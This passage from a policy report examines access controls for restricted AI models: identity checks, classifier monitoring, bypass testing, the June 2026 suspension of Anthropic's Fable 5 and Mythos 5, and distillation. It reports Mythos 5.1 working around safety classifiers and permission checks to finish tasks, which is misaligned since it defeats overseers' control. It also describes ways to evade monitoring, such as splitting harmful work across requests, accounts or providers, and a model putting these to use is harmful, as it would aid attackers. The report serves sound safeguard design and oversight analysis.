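A customer can also get round the checks by paying someone with a genuine ID to open an account and hand it over. The selfie would match the passport, but neither would belong to the person using the account. Developers can make this more expensive. For example, when OpenAI introduced a separate check for organisations on its developer platform, it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. Requiring a physical security key also makes an account harder to sell to several people at once, though the seller can still send the key to a single buyer.

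Stolen accounts are a problem even when the original identity check was perfect. The Hacker News' *Zero Trust for AI Agents Starts With Fixing Zero Visibility* (2026) cites a case from METR in which an attacker got past the login of an app for AI agents, obtained an API key, and used $600,000 worth of AI services over three weeks. Replacing keys weekly, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, would have ended this sooner unless the attacker could also get the new key. Eliminating long-lived keys is better because it leaves much less to steal.

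An approved employee who turns to crime is the hardest case, because the person's identity, employer and qualifications are all genuine. Background checks may reveal past offences, but they can't predict a first one, and Anthropic relies on the employer to carry them out. Employers can limit the damage by giving access only to staff who need it and removing it when they change jobs. The developer is unlikely to discover the change of intent until it shows in how the person uses the model.

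TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment". OpenAI lists identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations among its controls. The attestations make it harder for a customer to claim later that they misunderstood the rules.

### Privacy

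Verification requires people to hand over sensitive information. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns a selfie into a template of the person's face. Unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak. The article also notes that Founders Fund, an investment firm led by Peter Thiel, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The chat platform Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

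Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, not to train models. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's systems, but one supplier then holds identity data for several companies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page does not say how long Persona keeps the data. It adds that the US Government Accountability Office has raised concerns about such concentrations of identity data.

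The objection is much stronger against checking everybody than against checking only people who want restricted capabilities. When a model's dangerous capabilities are restricted, the developer doesn't need to check most users. For the rest, a regulator could limit how long the developer may store the images and require it to delete them after making a decision, keeping only a record of the result.

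### Independent and foreign researchers

Many good security researchers work alone, which generally rules them out of the higher tiers. As Anthropic points out, the Defense Access tier does cover researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, but it still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks in the test of Opus 5.5. An independent researcher whose work resembles those tasks would have to join or set up a firm.

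A formal definition of a security researcher can exclude almost everyone who does the work. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on the rules for security research, reports that a legal defence in the reform of Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers only 300 of 69,600 researchers. A developer that used an equally narrow definition would turn away more than 99% of these researchers.

Access can also depend on where the customer is. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic accepts photo IDs from most countries but not all. A developer can reasonably argue that it should not approve people it cannot check. However, foreign hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so excluding the people who defend them has a downside. Accreditation bodies in other countries could do some of the checking. Nationality, which came up in the suspension of June 2026, is a separate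 matter, and a driving licence usually doesn't prove it.

Some refusals will be mistakes. In *“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant complained of being refused after passing the identity check and was told that the programme did not support retries or appeals. Under OpenAI's current guidance, the system may offer another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply.

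A simple calculation shows why appeals matter. Let m be the share of applicants with bad intentions, s the share of those whom the check stops, and f the share of honest applicants whom it wrongly refuses. The share of refusals that fall on honest people is

f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + sm]

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of 10,000 applicants are dishonest, and that the check refuses 80% of the dishonest applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would refuse 80 dishonest people and 495 honest ones, so 86% of refusals would be mistakes. It would also approve 20 dishonest people. A stricter check would approve fewer dishonest people but probably refuse more honest ones. A second review by a person could correct some of the mistaken refusals without lowering the standard for everyone, but it would also give dishonest applicants another chance.

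### Cost

Applicants have to spend money and time on the checks. A large bank already has certified testers, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have none of these, and would also have to pay for a plan that includes the model.

Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for subsidised access.

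However, credits cover only the use of a model, not the certificates or equipment an applicant needs to qualify for access. A developer could lend security keys to small groups and accept a public record of repaired flaws in place of an expensive certificate. It would also have to pay for more human reviewers, because such a record takes longer to check than a registration number.

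## Monitoring how the model is used

An approved customer may turn dishonest, and most users of a hazard-restricted model never go through verification at all. Usage monitoring can cover everyone, because it examines what people ask the model to do. It has four steps:

1. A classifier checks each request and answer as it passes through the developer's servers.
2. If the exchange looks dangerous, the system blocks it or sends the request to a weaker model.
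3. The developer stores records for a limited time, and automated systems search them for patterns across conversations and accounts.
4. The developer restricts or closes accounts that appear to be misusing the model.

### Checking requests and answers

Anthropic's check for cyberattacks begins with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model processes text. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate language model. Whether the system blocks the conversation depends on the outputs of both.

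To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited exchanges and added variations that imitate the bypasses it worries about most. Automated attackers then supplied more examples. The company gave extra weight to long tasks that the model does mostly on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible.

Such a task can be well under way before the classifier reacts. In a test called ExploitBench, models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, or steps in the exchange. An attacker could keep whatever the model had produced by then.

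Fable usually hands flagged requests to an older model, so programmers whose legitimate requests are flagged still get an answer instead of a refusal. But the arrangement is only as safe as the older model, which keeps some of the dangerous skill. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.8, Fable's fallback for cybersecurity, did so in 8.8%.

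### The safety margin

In effect, a classifier scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which to block it. Some harmless requests look dangerous and some harmful ones look innocent, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. With a lower cut-off, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

A developer that wants a safety margin sets the cut-off low enough to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request then has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and a classifier it added in June 2026 flagged harmless coding work even more often. The company went further still in biology, launching the model with almost all queries on the subject blocked, according to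 its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The margin also limits the damage from many bypasses. A minor bypass only gets an attacker into the margin, where the answers are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

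Users who dislike the margin tend to compare Fable with a version that blocks less. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they should compare it with having only the older Opus model for every request, since that was the real alternative. This argument is strong for someone who meets the safeguards in one session out of twenty but weak for a virologist, whose work falls almost entirely inside the blocked area and who gets little from Fable that Opus does not already provide.

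### How far false alarms have fallen

False alarms, in which a classifier flags a harmless request, lose a developer customers as well as goodwill. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of classifier interventions.

Anthropic announced the first large reduction on 7 August. It had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It had then retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design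 stayed blocked.

The second reduction came with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from the new permission to look for flaws in source code, which left the classifier with less to block and so would have reduced interventions even if its accuracy hadn't improved.

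Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides separate evidence that accuracy also improved. It reports a test on purely defensive coding, such as repairing known flaws, which the rules were never meant to block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. The classifier still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form a computer runs. Attackers often have only this form, while defenders usually have the source code.

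The 60% and 85% figures come from Anthropic and show how large each reduction was, but not how many harmless requests the classifiers still block. A regulator would need that number, broken down by profession, to judge how much a restriction hinders legitimate users.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct.

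The arithmetic is the same as for refused applicants. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, and the detector flags a share s of the harmful requests and f of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

When harmful requests are this rare, catching a larger share of them hardly helps. A detector that caught every harmful request would add one correct flag, while halving the share of harmless requests that are flagged would remove about 50,000 false flags.

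Customer verification can lower f. Suppose security testers and biologists cause 80% of the false alarms, and they all move to a separate version of the model for vetted users. About 20,000 false alarms remain among the public, so about one flag in 200 is correct. If the checks have worked, the vetted group contains very few dishonest people, and the same detector would be wrong about its members even more often. This is a good reason to give vetted users a more permissive classifier.

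A second check helps more. If another detector is equally accurate, makes unrelated mistakes, and examines only what the first one flagged, it keeps 98 of the 99 correct flags and removes all but about 1,000 of the false ones.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One detector, professionals served separately | 99 | 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
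| Two detectors | 98 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Two detectors, professionals served separately | 98 | 200 | 1 in 3 |

Real detectors make correlated mistakes. Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably both misclassify a harmless question about computer viruses. If the second detector cleared only 90% of the false alarms, about one flag in 100 would be correct.

These numbers affect what a developer can reasonably do about a flag. A single flag is enough to send a request to a weaker model, because this inconveniences the user little. Closing accounts on the same evidence would shut out hundreds of innocent customers for each guilty one. The developer needs a repeated pattern or a person's judgement before closing an account. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to review the flags from one detector in the example, or about 90 hours to review those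 that remain after the second check.

### Tests by attackers

The *International AI Safety Report* put skilled attackers' success rate at about half. Tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026 suggest that bypasses have since become much harder to find, but the methods differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered rewards for bypassing similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts, totaling roughly 1,000 hours of effort, produced two bypasses, each of which worked on only one of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes. However, a real attacker might automate attacks through the API or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which the participants could not do.

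Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could go back in this way. The attacker completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, each with its usual safeguards.

Within a few hours, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found a bypass that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute described these as interim results from a short period of testing. Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known bypasses on single harmful requests, and none worked.

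The safeguards therefore seem to stop people who copy a method from the internet, but a skilled team can make progress in days. Anthropic similarly does not consider its classifiers perfectly robust and expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Outside testers also found Fable 5.1's safeguards hard to bypass. Anthropic reports that the testing firm 10a Labs sent the model over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

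If blocking stops the best attackers for only a few days, the developer has to detect them in that time. Someone trying to break a safeguard will usually fail many times first, and a developer that keeps records can see those failures.

### Stored records and confidentiality

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who keeps rewording the same request, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets past the safeguards. A state's espionage campaign may look like ordinary programming until a classifier can compare many requests.

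For this reason, since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for 30 days by default on all its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Its staff cannot normally read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

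The policy conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer discards requests and answers after processing. Many businesses in regulated industries rely on this because strict rules govern who may see the documents they hold, such as privileged legal papers or drug safety reports. A hospital that cannot let a supplier store patient records could not use Fable on those terms, even if its staff were trustworthy.

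Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers to address this problem. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find staff to handle the warnings.

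Having customers investigate suspicious use should work well when an outsider has broken into a customer's account. A bank wants to know that someone has stolen an employee's password, and it can investigate faster than Anthropic could. The arrangement works much less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because a dishonest firm would be reviewing the evidence against itself. The classifiers that check each request would still apply, but they are what a patient attacker tries to get around.

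OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, deals with this problem more directly. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send the full alert to the customer. OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and may share the conversations in its defence. OpenAI can therefore suspend a dishonest firm without reading its data, but it has to trust its detector more than it would if its staff could check the conversations. The earlier arithmetic shows that this trust is justified only if the detector relies on more than one flag.

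When a model is brought back with restrictions, a sensible rule would let customers keep their own records as long as the developer is told of any serious alert. An independent reviewer could examine the conversations when the customer and the developer disagree.

In late 2026 there was still a gap in monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would arrive in phases from the autumn, and that eligible customers could meanwhile use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement if someone misuses it. Eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program can similarly use Mythos 5.2 with zero data retention if they already have it. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards than Fable, and if an intruder took over a member's account, there might be no record of what the intruder had asked.

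### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

A classifier can only assess the content it is given, so an attacker may divide a harmful project into parts that each look innocent. The model can sometimes detect this within one conversation. In a test of Mythos 5, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time. Anthropic reports that the model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. It could not have done this if each request had come in a new conversation.

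The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, but never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, its testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as explanations of a type of flaw or small, harmless tools. Six of these sessions failed. In the other four, the testers obtained a working attack by having a less capable model supply the crucial dangerous steps.

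Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results without Fable. If so, Fable added little risk in these cases. But the flaws were already public, and a harder project might depend more on Fable. The test also shows why a classifier cannot block every piece. Defenders and students ask for the same explanations and tools, so blocking them all would bring back many of the false alarms that Anthropic has spent months reducing.

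Searching stored records can help connect the pieces of a project, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Suppose that a developer investigates any account that makes five slightly suspicious requests in a month, and that a project needs twelve. One account making all twelve would be investigated, but three accounts making four each would not. The developer may be able to link the accounts through payment details, devices or similar documents. Identity verification helps too, because each extra account then needs another identity. An attacker can also space out the requests, since a search of 30 days of records will not connect a request in March with one in June.

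Misuse is harder to detect when someone spreads the work across providers. If they ask one company's model for half of a program and another's for the rest, neither company has the whole project in its records. Developers could warn each other about stolen accounts and new methods of attack without exchanging customers' conversations. That would help against a group that uses the same method repeatedly, but probably not against a single project with no history. Sharing the conversations would reveal more, but few customers would accept the loss of privacy.

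*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use AI models. Commercial technology for 15 of them is already in use. But Ansari concludes that the methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, and that none is adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. Restricted models stay on the developer's servers, which makes cooperation easier to secure. A regulator still has to assume that monitoring will catch careless and moderately skilled users much more often than it catches a foreign intelligence service.

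The model can also get around the monitoring on its own. Anthropic found rare cases during internal use in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish its assigned task. These and a few related cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored, a count that leaves out anything the monitoring missed. Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Before a restart, a regulator should therefore ask for tests in which the model tries to evade the monitoring, as well as tests by outside attackers.

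## The suspension and return of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and later let it bring them back under conditions. This is the closest real case so far of a halt followed by a restricted return. Unlike a pause in development, it stopped one company from deploying two models, and it lasted 18 days. Anthropic's older models stayed in service, and other developers kept training and selling theirs.

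### The shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that nobody had objected. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, as Herrera and Nolan recount in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

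On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order from the Commerce Department. The order required Anthropic to get a licence from the department before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

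### The nationality problem

The order relied on the idea of a deemed export, where giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as users abroad. Lawyers questioned whether export law applies to a model that people use only through a server, but Anthropic complied.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the only way to be sure of complying was to shut out Americans too. Suppose a software firm in Boston had 40 employees using Fable, six of them foreign. Anthropic would know the firm's name and how it paid, but not which employees were American. Collecting that information from every customer would have taken far longer than an evening. Even then, the firm would have had to split its team, because the six foreign employees would have lost access. Camille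 Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and push people into less visible workarounds.

The department later avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. When it partly restored access to Mythos 5, it exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and every approved organisation, so nobody had to check their nationality. A regulator that wants to restrict some users without shutting out the rest should choose a category that the developer already checks.

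### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic chose its customers. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the government approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The firm named in some reports denied having links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before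 Fable came out.

The government also objected to how Anthropic responded to the bypass. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks.

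There was a case for acting even if Amazon's results were not alarming in themselves. Outsiders had found a way past the safeguards within two days of release, and a foreign intelligence service might have got further. Anthropic had also said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually.

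### The critics' reasons

Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the results the company had seen as a small number of minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that no developer could launch a model if a narrow bypass were reason enough to recall one.

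Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Many less capable ones could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with open weights. In one case Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write it too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order. They said it had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it.

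Anthropic's finding is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because success on flaws that weak models can find doesn't show whether the same technique would also have worked on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability to find such flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's tests better support the government's worry, since its testers sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack after a few days' work. Reports that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass would have strengthened the government's case much more, but Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

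### The return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer it to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so returning it first seems odd if the danger lay in the model alone, but makes sense if the government trusted a list of known customers more than it trusted classifiers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

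For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier with help from the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. The change caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

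The new classifier probably reduced the danger very little. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could identify the same flaws. Anthropic also says CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the classifier can't be the only reason the government changed its mind, and Anthropic's other promises probably mattered as much.

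Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw the letter. In it, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity. The department could require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised to:

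- give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards
- notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Most of these promises concern how Anthropic works with the government and do not limit what the models may do. They resemble the conditions a regulator might set for a restart, except that the two sides negotiated them after the shutdown. Nobody had published what Anthropic would have to show to get its models back. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had urged the department to explain the threat and the steps that would resolve it. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, concluded in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026)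 that the immediate crisis had passed but that the terms needed careful scrutiny.

Since September, Anthropic has let anyone use Fable to look for software flaws, so every user can now get much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get.

### A scale for judging bypasses

Part of the quarrel was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious a bypass was. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in software. It has four criteria:

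| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Weaker models or other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks does it work on? | One flaw | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
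| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn it? | It takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

A bypass could greatly help an expert hacker and still be very hard to use, because capability gain concerns skill in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example when nobody can repair the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

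Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high for capability gain. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The scale would have helped in June by making both sides state how much capability they thought the bypass added. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's bypass would have scored at or near zero for capability gain. That score would have favoured Anthropic, which drafted the scale, so an independent body should do the scoring in disputes like this one.

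Because the scale compares bypasses with existing tools, a bypass can also be rated less serious after a competitor releases a stronger model, even though the public is no safer. This is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, but a regulator also needs to track the total danger from all models. The scale rates bypasses, so it would not have settled the government's doubts about Anthropic's customers. Anthropic proposes to start emergency repairs immediately for the most severe bypasses, but its draft sets no level at which a developer should take a model offline.

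### What the case shows about each control

Because the weights were closed, Anthropic was able to shut off both models. It did so within five hours of receiving the order, and asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Nobody could have shut off Kimi K2.7 this way, because people already had copies of its weights.

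The power to switch off the models also worried people who depended on them. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable, and French politicians called for Europe to control its own AI. If foreign customers respond by choosing models they can run themselves, switching off an American model will provide less protection next time.

Licences allowed Mythos to return to some customers while others waited. The approved list limited who could use the model, while Anthropic's own terms governed what they could use it for. A government and a developer may disagree about which customers to trust, as they did over the Korean firm. Before a restart, they should settle who makes the final decision.

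Customer verification failed at a task Anthropic had not designed it for. The order excluded people by nationality rather than conduct, so the case provides little evidence of how well identity checks keep out criminals.

**Usage monitoring** played no visible part in finding the bypass, which Amazon's tests revealed. This is not surprising if Anthropic is right that the bypass involved only routine defensive work, because such requests would look much like those of ordinary users. But Anthropic had kept records of Fable's use since its release, partly to investigate bypasses, and could have searched them for other people using the technique. Its account of the episode did not say whether it had. The results of such a search might have confirmed or weakened the suspicion about a Chinese-linked group.

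The case can't show how well the four controls would work together over many years. Fable had been public for only three days when the order came, which was too short to learn how much misuse the controls prevented. Anthropic also had strong reasons to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public while competitors were free to take its customers. During a general pause, a developer's competitors would be restricted too, so it might feel less pressure to accept the government's conditions.

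### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government handled OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit it to a small group of approved partners before any wider release. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back. Quartz (2026) reports that there were to be 20 partners, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

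OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company shared the partners' names with the government and used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without getting in the way of normal work. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making them the default, because they keep the best tools from defenders and other users. After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July.

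Releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group first was much less disruptive than a recall. No hospital or software firm had to stop using the model overnight, and OpenAI could improve its safeguards while it still knew every customer. Defenders outside the group had to wait about two weeks for the model, a delay that is easier to overlook because they had never had it.

It is unclear how voluntary this was. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so refusing would have been very risky. OpenAI also pointed out that it and the government were working without finalised standards for such releases. A regulator could use the same two stages to bring models back after a pause, but it should publish in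 advance the test results a developer needs before expanding access from the first group of customers to the public.

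## Distillation: copying a restricted model through its answers

Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours in June 2026 because the weights were closed, but it could not take back the answers customers had already received. A competitor that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model on them, a process called distillation, without breaking into the developer's servers.

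### From answers to a trained model

A distiller writes a large set of requests, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, throws out the poor ones and trains its own model, the student, to write the rest. If x is a request and y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training changes the student's weights to reduce

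−Σ<sub>t</sub> log p<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

where p<sub>S</sub> is the probability the student gives to the next token. The total is high when the student would have written something quite different, and it falls as the student learns to answer as the teacher did. Developers train models on human writing in the same way.

The calculation uses the teacher's answers but not its weights. The original method, from 2015, also needed the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Companies do not give customers those probabilities, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. So most of what people now call distillation is training on text another model wrote.

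The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task or clean up training data from other sources. Distillers particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before it answers, because these show the student how to reach an answer.

The student does not become a copy of the teacher. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from, staff who know how to train it, and a lot of computing power.

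### The disclosures of February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted to copy skills such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

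Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

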